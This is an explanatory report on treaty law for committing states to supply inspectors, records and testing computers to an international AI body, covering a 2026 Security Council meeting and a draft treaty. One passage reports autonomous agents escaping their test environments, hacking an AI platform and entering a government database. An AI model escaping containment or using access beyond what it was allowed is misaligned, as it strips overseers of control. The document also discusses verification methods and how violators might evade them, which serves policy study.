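# Binding States to Supply Monitoring and Enforcement Capacity to an International AI Body

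## What a standby commitment is and where AI enforcement stands

A standby commitment is a state's promise to keep named people, equipment, data or facilities ready and to supply them when an international body calls for them. States have made, or tried to make, such promises for soldiers, weapons inspectors and border guards. Whether they could do the same for policing artificial intelligence is a newer question that depends on the same body of treaty law.

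Suppose governments have agreed to ban AI training runs above a certain size and have set up an international AI body to monitor the ban. (A training run is the computation that produces an AI model; a large one uses many thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months.) The body's staff suspect, based on power data and chip sales records, that a company has begun a forbidden run. The run may finish within weeks, and after that anyone with access can copy the model onto ordinary storage drives and move it elsewhere. The staff need inspectors who can read a data centre's logs, satellite images of the site, and secure computers for testing what the inspectors find. The body owns almost none of this, so others must supply it within days.

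General international law does not oblige a state to lend its staff or machines to an international organisation. The duty has to come from a treaty the state has accepted, or from the decision of a body whose authority it has accepted by treaty, such as the UN Security Council. The call is the decision that requires a state to supply the capacity it promised. That capacity can be for monitoring or enforcement. Monitoring capacity includes the inspectors, chip records, power data and testing computers that show whether states and companies keep the rules. Enforcement capacity is used to stop or penalise a violator, and ranges from export cut-offs and sanctions to armed force.

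At the start of December 2026, no international body had powers of this kind over AI. Most of the evidence therefore comes from collective security, arms control and EU border law. The comparison with AI is imperfect because a government can order its own soldiers and weapons inspectors abroad, but many of the people who understand large training runs work for private companies, which also own most of the chips and the logs.

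### Four duties that are easily confused

A state that "commits capacity" may have promised to negotiate an agreement, to keep capacity ready, to supply it on call, or to accept how the international body uses it.

A duty to negotiate is the lightest of these commitments. The state must negotiate in good faith, but it owes no inspectors until there is an agreement. The Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), ruled on such a duty in 1931, in a dispute over a closed railway line between Lithuania and Poland. Both governments had undertaken to negotiate, and the question was whether Lithuania therefore had to reopen the line. The court held that an obligation to negotiate does not imply an obligation to reach agreement. A treaty can be worded to require more. In its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, the ICJ read the Non-Proliferation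 Treaty as obliging states to bring disarmament talks to a conclusion, though thirty years later they have not done so. The best-known promise to negotiate about standby capacity is Article 43 of the UN Charter, on armed forces for the Security Council.

A duty to keep capacity ready applies long before any emergency. For example, a state that promised twenty inspectors at 72 hours' notice would have to recruit, vet and train them on current hardware, and pay them through years in which no call may come. If the roster fell to twelve, the state would already be in breach, though outsiders may not find out unless the agreement also provides for reports or exercises. A state that promised computing facilities will want to rent out the chips in the meantime, because idle chips are expensive, so it needs a legal right to clear them at short notice.

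How firmly a state is bound to supply capacity on call depends on who decides when it is due. If the international body's decision is enough, the state has given up its choice in advance. If the agreement asks the state to contribute "where possible", or after its own assessment of the case, the state has kept most of that choice and can often refuse without breaking the agreement. Timing matters as much as discretion, because a clause that allows ninety days for a reply is of little use against a training run that ends in sixty.

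A state that supplies capacity may still try to control how the body uses it. A government may send inspectors and then object when the body assigns them to a data centre owned by one of its own companies. It may share satellite images on condition that nobody else sees them, which prevents the body from showing the evidence to the state it accuses. Enforcement capacity raises the stakes, because a country that stops chip exports at the body's request loses trade and may face retaliation, and a country that sends troops will want a say in their orders. A duty to accept use settles these matters in advance instead of leaving each one open to negotiation during a crisis.

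The suspected state's duty to admit inspectors falls under the main agreement on AI, and no standby commitment by other states can replace it.

### How a treaty comes to bind

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, adopted in 1969 and in force since 1980, sets out the general rules for treaties. It defines a treaty as a written agreement between states under international law, whatever its title, so a "protocol", a "memorandum" or an exchange of letters can be a treaty.

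A major international agreement usually takes effect in four steps. Representatives first sign the text. Each government then obtains any approval its own law requires, commonly a vote in parliament. Next, the state ratifies the treaty, or accepts it as binding, normally by depositing a formal document with the treaty's custodian. Finally, the treaty enters into force on the date or under the conditions set in its text.

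When a treaty requires ratification, signing it does not by itself oblige a state to perform it. Under Article 18 of the Convention, the signatory only has to refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and it can end even that duty by making clear that it will not join. A state that had signed but not ratified an AI standby treaty would therefore not have to supply inspectors.

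Entry into force can be the hardest step. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has been open for signature since 1996 but is still not in force, because it requires ratification by 44 named states and several of them, including the United States and China, have not ratified. If the drafters of an AI treaty similarly required ratification by every state with large data centres, any one of those states could hold it up, but without that requirement the treaty might start without the states that matter most. Provisional application, under Article 25 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, is a partial solution because it lets states agree to apply a treaty before it formally binds them. Syria did this with the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, a month before the convention entered into force for it.

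A political pledge can look much like a treaty, but breaking it has different consequences. A state that breaches a treaty is legally responsible and must stop the breach and make good the damage, and other states may be entitled to respond with countermeasures. A state that drops a pledge loses reputation and goodwill. The difference depends on whether the parties undertook legal obligations, and the text and circumstances count for more than what a minister later claims to have meant. In 1994 the ICJ held that Bahrain was bound by the signed minutes of a meeting with Qatar, although Bahrain's foreign minister said he had never intended a binding agreement. Drafters who want only a pledge therefore tend to write that governments "intend" or "will seek" to do something, and often add that the document creates no legal obligations.

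International AI diplomacy has mostly taken the second form. The AI summits that Britain, South Korea and France organised produced only non-binding pledges, according to WSOC-TV's *AI's double-edged sword*, a report on a September 2025 Security Council debate. Pledges have an advantage in a fast-moving field because governments can agree on them in weeks and revise them without a new round of ratification. But an international body that has to plan an inspection around pledges cannot know what governments will supply.

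### Domestic law as an excuse

Once a treaty is in force, three articles of the Vienna Convention determine how far a state can fall back on its own law.

Article 26 sets out the basic rule that a treaty in force binds its parties and they must perform it in good faith (*pacta sunt servanda*). Under Article 27, a party may not invoke its internal law to justify a failure to perform. So a government that has promised inspectors cannot justify failing to send them on the grounds that parliament never voted the money, a privacy statute blocks data transfers, or a court has forbidden the deployment.

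The ICJ applied the rule in Belgium's case against Senegal, decided in 2012. Senegal had failed to prosecute Hissène Habré, the former president of Chad, as the Convention against Torture required. Its courts found that they lacked jurisdiction, and Senegal did not pass the necessary legislation until 2007. The ICJ accepted neither fact as a justification. The point about legislation is the important one for standby commitments, because a state that ratifies first and leaves the implementing law for later bears the risk of any delay.

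Article 27 determines which state is in the wrong, but it cannot make a state deploy inspectors. If a domestic court blocks the deployment, officials will normally obey the court, leaving the state in breach and the international body without the people it called for. Drafters can also weaken the rule's effect through the wording of a treaty. If the treaty obliges a state to supply capacity "in accordance with its constitutional processes", domestic law becomes part of the obligation, and a state whose parliament refuses may still have complied.

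Under the narrow exception in Article 46, a state may challenge its consent to a treaty as a violation of its internal law only if the violation was manifest and concerned a rule of fundamental importance about competence to conclude treaties. "Manifest" means objectively evident to any state acting in good faith and in line with normal practice. Nigeria relied on this exception against Cameroon, arguing that its head of state had signed a 1975 maritime boundary declaration without the approval that Nigeria's constitution required. In 2002 the ICJ agreed that rules on the authority to sign treaties are of fundamental importance. But it rejected Nigeria's argument because a limit on a head of state's authority is not manifest unless the state has at least properly publicised it, and because states have no general duty to keep track of one another's constitutional developments.

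The exception also covers only who may conclude treaties and by what procedure. If a government ratifies an AI agreement correctly and its highest court later finds that inspections of private data centres violate a constitutional right, Article 46 would not help, because the government consented properly. Even a state with a sound claim can lose it under Article 45 if it learns of the defect and continues to act as though the treaty were valid.

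Two countries whose participation would matter a good deal, the United States and France, are not parties to the Convention. The United States signed it in 1970 but has never ratified it. The rules in Articles 26 and 27 also bind states as customary international law, which reduces the effect of not being a party. It is less certain how far Article 46 reflects customary law.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

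The political conditions for a binding AI commitment are much less developed than the law. The most prominent recent test of opinion was a ministerial meeting of the Security Council on 23 September 2026, which France convened as that month's president. The Council had met on AI before, but the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) describes this as its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including loss of human control. The meeting had gained some urgency in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's autonomous agents escaped from their test environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for open-source AI. On the day of the meeting, Australia's prime minister added to it by disclosing that an OpenAI agent had got into a government health statistics database.

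Several outside speakers made proposals that would require monitoring capacity. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed verification systems that states could use to assess frontier models and check one another's commitments. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face suggested mandatory sharing of full agent traces, the step-by-step records of what an AI agent has done. Xinhua does not report any speaker discussing which states would provide the inspectors or computers.

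The United States opposed global governance of AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council, "A prosperous future will not be secured by a global regulator," according to MeriTalk's *White House Brings Trump's 'Superintelligence' Push to UN Security Council*. He wanted each country to legislate for its own people, and The Indian Express quotes him as saying that the Council and similar bodies should share best practices "to build domestic capacity". He also warned that even dialogue must not "drift towards global governance", according to Yeni Şafak's *US 'totally rejects' globalist controls on superintelligence at UN*.

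This refusal carries more weight than one government's vote because the United States can veto any substantive Council resolution. OpenAI and Anthropic are also American companies, so much of the expertise and many of the records that an international body would need are under American jurisdiction. But Kratsios was speaking about global institutions, which leaves room for agreements between individual governments, and Washington was discussing one with Beijing at the time. Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that before President Trump received President Xi on 24 September, the two sides had discussed a notification system for AI incidents that rise to the level of national security. In October, the Center on International Cooperation referred to a narrow US–China deal on such incidents. Notification shares information that a government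 already has, but does not supply anyone else with inspectors or testing computers.

China's position is friendlier to international institutions but vague about their powers. Its ambassador, Fu Cong, called for better regulatory frameworks, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and wanted the UN to be the main channel of AI governance, according to Xinhua's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). He hoped for an early global framework with broad consensus and praised the new AI cooperation organisation in Shanghai. In the same speech, he defended each country's right to choose its own AI technology and attacked exclusive "small circles" in science. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) describes China as not opposed to international oversight within the UN framework. That is a much weaker position than agreeing to admit foreign inspectors to Chinese data centres or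 to send Chinese inspectors abroad on another body's orders.

Of the Council's five permanent members, France went furthest towards proposing an institution. Its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, urged states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global governance mechanism, according to the Xinhua report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (尚 and 谭, 2026). He also compared the moment with the start of the atomic age and argued that the international community must regulate AI as it had regulated the atom, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي يحذّرون من «أخطار وجودية»*. The comparison suggests inspections, since nuclear regulation relies on them, but neither report mentions Barrot offering French personnel or facilities. France also made the legal argument that AI falls within the Council's responsibility for peace and security because it makes dangerous cyber, biological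 and chemical expertise easier to obtain.

Russia, another veto holder, took the opposite view on where authority should lie. 尚 and 谭 report its deputy ambassador as saying that states should decide on controls at national level, and that international dialogue should be intergovernmental and based on consensus. Renata Dwan of the UN Foundation, who worked on the Global Digital Compact negotiations at the UN, told the podcast host Mark Leon Goldberg that some developing countries had suspected that talk of AI safety was a way to deny them access, as with nuclear non-proliferation. She now sees more agreement on safety and risk management. A standby scheme in which rich countries supply all the inspectors could easily revive that suspicion.

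The UN's two main AI institutions cannot call on states for inspectors. *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026) describes both. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026, is a forum for discussion. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which published a preliminary report there, assesses evidence.

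Britain has since become the most active of the five permanent members. At the Council its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, argued that governments must be able to see and assess what AI companies do, and spoke of work towards a single set of global principles and standards, as the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Foreign Secretary Address to the UNSC on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows. On 30 November the prime minister, Andy Burnham, went further and announced that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, the group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for it:

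- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in
- developers are open about the risks and quick to report incidents
- independent experts can check how developers manage those risks
- the public can be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors cannot get hold of it.

Almost any version of the guardrail on independent experts would need monitoring capacity. But the announcement does not mention a treaty, and the G20 normally works through declarations that carry political weight but no legal force. Details were still missing on 27 November, when the government said in a written answer that it would set out its full G20 priorities only after the group's Miami summit (UK Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

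Burnham also said he was opening the capabilities and expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, the government body that tests frontier models, to other countries. This offer comes closer to supplying monitoring capacity than anything else these governments put forward that autumn, but Britain could withdraw it without breaking any agreement. The announcement specifies no staff numbers or response time, and it gives no international body the right to call on the institute.

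## What an AI agreement would ask states to supply

Britain's offer to open its AI Security Institute to other countries concerns people who can test models. An international AI body that policed a limit on training would also need chip and data-centre records, power data, secure testing computers, satellite and other intelligence, and a way to cut off exports. What a government can promise depends on who holds each of these now and whether it can leave the country. A ministry can easily copy a sales record and send it abroad, but if it lends an inspector, it has to do without that person at home. Some powers, such as stopping a shipment at the border, can be used only by the state itself.

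### Who holds the capacity now

Companies hold most of the records that show where AI chips are. Nvidia designs the vast majority of the chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced processors in them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) puts TSMC's market share at around 90%. The paper is a full draft treaty with commentary, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit. Server makers such as Dell and Lenovo know who bought the finished machines. Records are the easiest capacity for a state to promise, because it can require all these firms to report to it and then pass a copy to the international body.

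An agreement between the United States and China would not cover TSMC's records without some arrangement for Taiwan, which most governments do not recognise as a state. Scher and colleagues cite a nuclear precedent in which Taiwan, though not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty, admits inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) under a three-way agreement with the agency and the United States. Sales records also don't show where smuggled chips end up. Scher and colleagues estimate that smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia AI chip, into China.

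Code, training data and logs inside a data centre are more sensitive than sales records, because they show how a company builds its models and may contain medical or classified information. A government could supply access to this material by letting inspectors read it on site and forbidding them to take anything away.

Electricity companies and data-centre operators hold the power data. An H100 chip draws about 700 watts, so 100,000 of them need about 70 megawatts, excluding cooling. Scher and colleagues consider electricity records less sensitive than most other evidence, and a state can copy them as easily as sales records. However, they judge that power monitoring helps to find clusters of 10,000 chips or more, but not clusters of 1,000. A large reading also proves little by itself, because an aluminium smelter uses a similar amount of power, so someone has to inspect the site. Finer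 measurements inside a known data centre might reveal what the chips are doing, although Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought this would be difficult if a capable state were trying to deceive the verifier.

Inspectors could start work before any new technology is ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of verification methods, rates on-site inspection as deployable now, and Scher and Thiergart judged that inspectors could begin counting chips and installing cameras as soon as states let them in. The review adds that inspections are labour-intensive and cannot provide continuous monitoring. It also cites Brundage and colleagues' finding that the most demanding kind of audit, with short-notice visits and destructive testing of sample chips, is not yet feasible.

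A state can lend inspectors only if it employs some, and people with the right skills are expensive. *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, estimates that senior engineers on frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million a year. Inspectors at the IAEA and the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) earn $80,000 to $130,000. A government that promised twenty AI inspectors would have to pay far above its normal scale or borrow staff from companies that the international body might later inspect.

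Secure testing computers are the furthest from being ready. To check a company's account of what its chips did, a verifier can rerun part of the declared work and see whether the results match. These computers must hold the company's code without leaking it, and both the inspecting and the inspected state must trust them to do so. Scher and Thiergart call such mutually trusted infrastructure "a tall order". *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper by Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), lists what still needs to be built, including small clusters that rival states can jointly secure. A government could set aside ordinary chips immediately, but a suspected state would have good reason not to load its most valuable code onto a rival's machine. The states would therefore have to build and vet the cluster jointly, well before it is first needed.

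National technical means are a state's own intelligence tools, such as satellites. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100s. Governments are unlikely to lend their spy satellites, and many hesitate to share even the images, because these reveal what the satellite can see. Agencies that do share usually apply the third-party rule, under which the recipient may not pass the material on without the originator's permission. Sharing still works sometimes, as when the IAEA used satellite images and documents from member states to investigate Iran's undeclared enrichment. But a duty to supply intelligence on request would be hard to enforce, since outsiders do not know what intelligence a state holds.

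States can enforce export cut-offs only through their own licensing and customs officials, so an international body that decided to stop exports would depend on a few governments to do it. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips, and two or three companies dominate the market for the memory that AI chips use. A binding promise from the Dutch government would therefore do more to enforce a cut-off than promises from many countries without a chip industry. Cut-offs would also work slowly, because a violator that cannot buy new chips can still finish a training run on the ones it has.

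### The MIRI draft

The MIRI draft of November 2025 is the most detailed attempt to turn these capacities into treaty duties. It would create a coalition with two organs. The Executive Council would at first consist only of the United States and China, which would decide by consensus and fund the regular budget. The Coalition Technical Body, led by a director-general, would coordinate monitoring, and either council member could veto the body's decisions.

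The draft measures training in floating-point operations, which are single arithmetic steps. It prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. For further training of existing models, the prohibition starts at 10²³. These limits are strict, since DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the state of the art in August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, about three times the cap for new models. The hardware rules apply to any cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips, which together cost around $500,000 in 2025.

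| Article | What a party hands over or opens | What a party does itself |
|---|---|---|
| IV: training | Advance reports on runs above 10²² operations, with supervised access to code and data; copies of the model on request | Bans runs above the limits and halts any it discovers |
| V: existing chips | A register of clusters within 120 days and an update at least every 90 days; 14 days' notice of chip transfers | Finds its clusters and moves them into declared facilities |
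| VI: production and trade | Access for those who monitor chip factories | Halts production that nobody can monitor; presumes against sales to outsiders |
| VII: chip use | Continuous access for on-site verification, which may include inspectors, cameras and sensors | Switches chips off if the technical body cannot verify their use; supports research on verification |
| VIII and IX: research | A representative for the technical body's research division | Bans research that brings superintelligence closer; gives a domestic agency power to impose penalties |
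| X: information and inspections | Access to a suspected site within 24 hours of the council's decision | Uses its national technical means to check compliance; protects whistleblowers |

Nearly all the obligations in the middle column concern the party's own territory. A country such as Brazil would report its chips and open its data centres to inspection, but would rarely have to send people or equipment to help inspect another country. Most of these obligations are duties of the inspected state, and few are standby commitments.

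The main exceptions fall on the United States and China. Inspectors representing both countries must be physically present at the facility and give written approval before any training run in the monitored range may begin. The two countries may also have to provide auditors who work permanently inside high-risk organisations. The draft does not specify how many inspectors each must keep or how quickly they must arrive, so either country could delay a third country's lawful training run by being slow to send them.

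The draft's provisions on intelligence are weaker. Article X has each party use its national technical means to check compliance, but the commentary says this stops short of an obligation to surveil. For activity in countries outside the agreement, parties are "encouraged, but not obligated" to cooperate. Scher and colleagues argue that no obligation is needed because superintelligence would threaten every state, so they will all watch one another anyway. That is a fair reason to expect surveillance but a poorer one to expect sharing, since a state that discovers a violation may prefer to protect its source or use the knowledge in private bargaining. The technical body, by contrast, must give the United States and China everything it receives, unfiltered.

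The call would be easy to block. A challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at short notice, requires consensus in the council, so the United States or China could stop an inspection of itself. Another version of the text, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It proposes a 15-member council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority could order a challenge inspection, no member could veto it, and all parties would pay for the agency. These rules would make a call much harder to block, which would also make the treaty harder for the United States and China to accept.

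Article XII of the MIRI draft allows a party to sabotage, seize or destroy the hardware involved if there is credible evidence that someone is trying to build superintelligence. The party would normally try sanctions and other steps first, and the other parties promise not to retaliate. The draft presents this as self-defence under Article 51 of the UN Charter, though many international lawyers would dispute that Article 51 permits such pre-emptive attacks. Article XII permits force but does not require it. The council can recommend such action and call for sanctions, but no state has promised standby aircraft or cyber units.

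New duties could arise without fresh consent, because amendments under Article XIV take effect once the Executive Council agrees on them. The United States and China could thus add a duty to supply inspectors without the other parties ratifying it.

The limits also leave little time to call on states for help. By the paper's figures, 1,000 H100s need about 12 days to reach 10²⁴ operations, 10,000 need 28 hours, and 100,000 need less than three hours. Frontier companies train for weeks because their runs use far more operations than this limit. At the largest sites, even access within 24 hours would be too late to prevent a breach, so the draft relies on permanent monitoring there and reserves challenge inspections for undeclared sites.

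### Other designs

Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent ways to verify what thousands of AI chips are doing. Three need hardware: security features in the chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, and sensors that record measurements such as power use. The other three rely on people, through whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work. Each could in principle provide assurance on its own, so verification would not fail just because one method did. The hardware methods will probably be possible to circumvent until substantial research is done, while the others need relatively little preparation.

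Consistent with this, Scher and Thiergart conclude that greater physical access can often replace technology that does not exist yet. An agreement in the next few years would therefore depend heavily on trained people, and their number would limit how many sites the international body could check. Devices might later take over much of the work. A standby clause drafted now should let the parties change the mix of people and devices without renegotiating the treaty.

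*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, proposed a design that would require much less of states than a roster of inspectors. An international organisation would certify whole jurisdictions, instead of companies or AI projects, for meeting agreed standards of oversight. Members would refuse imports of goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified jurisdictions, and could deny those jurisdictions specialised chips. Each state would supervise its own companies and enforce the import rules through its own trade law, so the organisation would need only enough staff to audit national regulators. The design's weak point is that auditors who mainly examine a regulator's procedures may not find a secret national project that the regulator is protecting.

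### The Shanghai agreement

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's UN ambassador praised at the Security Council, is the only one of these institutions to have advanced beyond a proposal. Twenty-nine states signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. The signatories included Russia, Brazil, Serbia, Cuba and Venezuela, along with 10 African and 12 Asian states, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.

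The agreement does not appear to require members to supply monitoring or enforcement capacity. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law at the University of the Aegean, has analysed its main provisions. The organisation is to match supply and demand for AI among its members, help them build capacity, align technical standards and promote the sharing of best practices, all in the civilian field. The only duty he describes for members is an annual contribution to the budget, on a scale based on the contribution classes of the Universal Postal Union. The organisation has a council and a secretariat, but he mentions no inspectorate.

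Magliveras thinks that WAICO might produce binding rules on AI without a new treaty. Such rules would still not give the council power to call for inspectors, and he describes no such power elsewhere. The council's voting rule is still relevant to a standby scheme. If the council cannot reach consensus, two-thirds of the members present and voting can decide, with a quorum of two-thirds of all members. With 29 members, the quorum would be 20, and if all 20 voted, 14 could carry a decision.

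Five more states (Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Vietnam) signed the agreement on 31 July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). In November, China's legislature became the first among the 38 founding members to approve it (EconoTimes, *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement*, 2026). The agreement enters into force after three ratifications, so it then needed at least two more. Magliveras expects the European Union to stay out because it already has its own AI law, and he doubts that the founders are much concerned with Western states. Without Western states, WAICO could not get access to Nvidia's sales records or ASML's exports, even if the agreement required its members to provide them.

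### What earlier treaties did about inspectors

Under the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk for thirteen years and checked the trucks that left it. Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah. The OPCW instead relies on about 100 international civil servants. To find out which model treaties tend to use, Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied the arms control database of Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre at a two-day research event in April 2026. The database contains 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. The researchers separated cases in which the parties inspect one another from those in which a new or existing organisation does the work.

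In bilateral treaties, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases and used an institution's inspectors in 4.9%. In multilateral treaties, the share using institutional inspectors was 47.4%. The paper attributes the gap to the difficulty of coordinating hundreds of mutual inspections, and adds that states find it harder to dismiss a neutral secretariat's findings as political. It concludes that a multilateral AI treaty requires its own inspectorate. The difference is large, but the dataset is so small that 4.9% of it is at most four mechanisms. More than half of the multilateral mechanisms did not use institutional inspectors, so these precedents are also compatible with a body that borrows staff from its members.

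Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras, electronic seals and the worldwide stations that detect nuclear tests, eight to nine times as often as inspectors from the parties did. Andersson Sundén and colleagues therefore propose continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud computing as the first layer of an AI regime, with visits to follow up anomalies. Nuclear test monitoring is only a partial model for AI, because an explosion sends a signal through the ground, while a training run uses power and gives off heat much as permitted computing does.

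The database also contains ten clauses that forbid interference with national technical means and seven that forbid concealment from them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues report that all are in bilateral treaties, and that a multilateral version for AI would be novel. That may be an overstatement, since Scher and colleagues find similar language in Article IV of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is multilateral although not in force. A promise not to block another state's satellites does not oblige a state to share its own images. The published counts cover who inspects under each kind of treaty, but not whether states sent the people they had promised or how long it took.

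### The case against AI arms control

Many of the doubts are political. The United States rejects a global regulator, and Scher and colleagues accept that in 2025 neither the US nor the Chinese government was worried enough to halt AI development. They suggest starting with joint declarations and voluntary disclosures and moving to binding limits later. This would make the first step easier but postpone any standby duties, and they also warn that chips will be harder to track the longer governments wait.

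A second difficulty is that AI chips have many legitimate uses. Andersson Sundén and colleagues note that sarin has no civilian use, whereas one cluster can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Inspectors may then have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, which is harder than checking whether a substance is present. The MIRI draft largely avoids this problem by counting operations. Baker and colleagues would identify which model, data and code a developer used and then run agreed tests, but they acknowledge that compliance with a technical rule does not prove that the rule addresses the danger.

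A limit on operations becomes less effective as algorithms improve. According to research cited by Scher and colleagues, the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over four years a developer could use 10²² operations to match what 10²⁴ achieve today, and the draft would allow that without approval. Scher and colleagues therefore propose restricting research into better algorithms as well. They describe this as normally a bad idea, but see no alternative if the limits are to last. It would mean monitoring people as well as machines, including interviewing some of the roughly 5,000 researchers they estimate work at the top companies.

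Critics worry that a system that registers chips, monitors training and tracks researchers could help an authoritarian government control its citizens. Scher and colleagues reply that narrow powers and multilateral controls would reduce the danger, and that a company or state with its own superintelligence would be a greater threat to freedom. The second argument will convince only those who think superintelligence is a realistic prospect. Baker and colleagues offer a more modest defence that does not depend on superintelligence. They propose leaving smaller users alone, using technology that protects confidential data, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement through the chips.

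Scher and Thiergart expect that a ban would lead violators to spread training across many smaller sites, each with perhaps a few thousand chips. They would therefore track chips from the factory onwards instead of searching for secret buildings. This is a good approach for new chips, but it is less reassuring for chips that smugglers have already moved. Finding those would take inspections, informants and intelligence.

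The pace of change in AI is a particular problem for standby capacity. The OPCW still largely uses inspection protocols from 1997, whereas Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. The MIRI draft lets the director-general change computing limits immediately in an emergency, and the change can stand for up to thirty days without council approval. Inspectors could not adapt as quickly, because a state would have to retrain them for each new generation of chips.

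None of these objections shows that a standby commitment is legally impossible, but they suggest that it should be narrow and that the agreement should specify who may trigger it.

### An example clause

The clause below is illustrative and does not come from any treaty or proposal. It covers only capacity a state can hand over, so it leaves out export cut-offs and national technical means. Twenty inspectors per state is modest, given that the Americans kept thirty at a single Soviet factory. Because a call requires a two-thirds vote, no single state can block one, including the state under suspicion.

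The 72-hour deadline is a compromise. It gives states time to brief and transport their staff, but a cluster of 10,000 H100s could pass the MIRI limit in less than half that time. The standing reports are meant to reveal suspicious growth in chips or power use before a run begins. States may refuse only on the listed grounds, which include no general exception for national interests. A company's objection is not a listed ground, although the company may have rights against inspection under its own country's constitution.

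An agreement could, for example, require each state to keep ready 20 inspectors qualified to examine AI chips and data-centre logs, and a secure testing cluster listed for that state in an annex. Each state would also report to the agency every 90 days on the location of AI chips in its territory and the power consumption of its large data centres. If two-thirds of the council's members voted to call on this capacity, each state would have to supply it, with an updated report, within 72 hours of the vote. A state could refuse only to the extent that an armed attack or natural disaster on its territory made the capacity unavailable, the deployment would expose its inspectors to serious physical danger, or the call exceeded the capacity it was required to keep ready. A state that refused would have to give written reasons within 24 hours of the vote and supply all capacity that the ground for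 refusal did not affect.

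## Forces on call under the UN Charter

All 193 UN member states have already committed, under Article 43 of the Charter, to make armed forces, assistance and facilities available to the Security Council when it calls for them. The article is in Chapter VII, which allows the Council to impose binding measures against threats to peace. The League of Nations had relied on each member to act against an aggressor by itself, and the Charter's drafters wanted the UN to have forces on call instead. In the 81 years since, no state has supplied any troops under Article 43. Cold War politics explain much of this failure, but the article's design contributed to it, and an AI treaty could easily copy that design.

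### From the undertaking to the call

Article 43(1) obliges every member to provide forces, but only "in accordance with a special agreement or agreements". A special agreement is a treaty between the Security Council and a member state or group of member states. It must specify the numbers and types of forces, their readiness and general location, and the facilities and assistance to be provided. Without one, a government cannot tell whether it must provide a brigade, a harbour or a right of passage, and the Council has nothing specific to call for.

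The Charter requires the Council to open the negotiations "as soon as possible". A state would then have to take part, but it would not have to accept the Council's terms. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), an advisory opinion on who pays for peacekeeping, the International Court of Justice thought that a state would be entitled, for example, to insist that the UN bear part of the cost of its contribution. So for now Article 43 amounts to a duty to negotiate, and a member that keeps no forces ready for the UN is not in breach.

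Each signatory then has to ratify its special agreement under its own constitution, even though it has already ratified the Charter. Republicans in Congress had kept the United States out of the League. In a research note on the Charter's origins, van der Merwe and Hadshar describe how Roosevelt and Truman gave senior Republicans major roles in the negotiations to keep legislators on their side this time. A separate vote on troops probably made the Charter easier to accept, and Congress reserved that vote for itself in the UN Participation Act of 1945. If a parliament rejects a special agreement, its state owes no troops and has probably not broken the Charter, since the Charter provides for the vote.

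Once a special agreement is in force, the Council can call on the state to supply what it promised. The Council would first have to determine that there is a threat to the peace, a breach of the peace or an act of aggression (Article 39), and conclude that measures short of force, such as sanctions, are inadequate (Article 42). The decision needs nine of the Council's fifteen votes, and any of the five permanent members can veto it. The state would then have to comply, even if its parliament had changed its mind.

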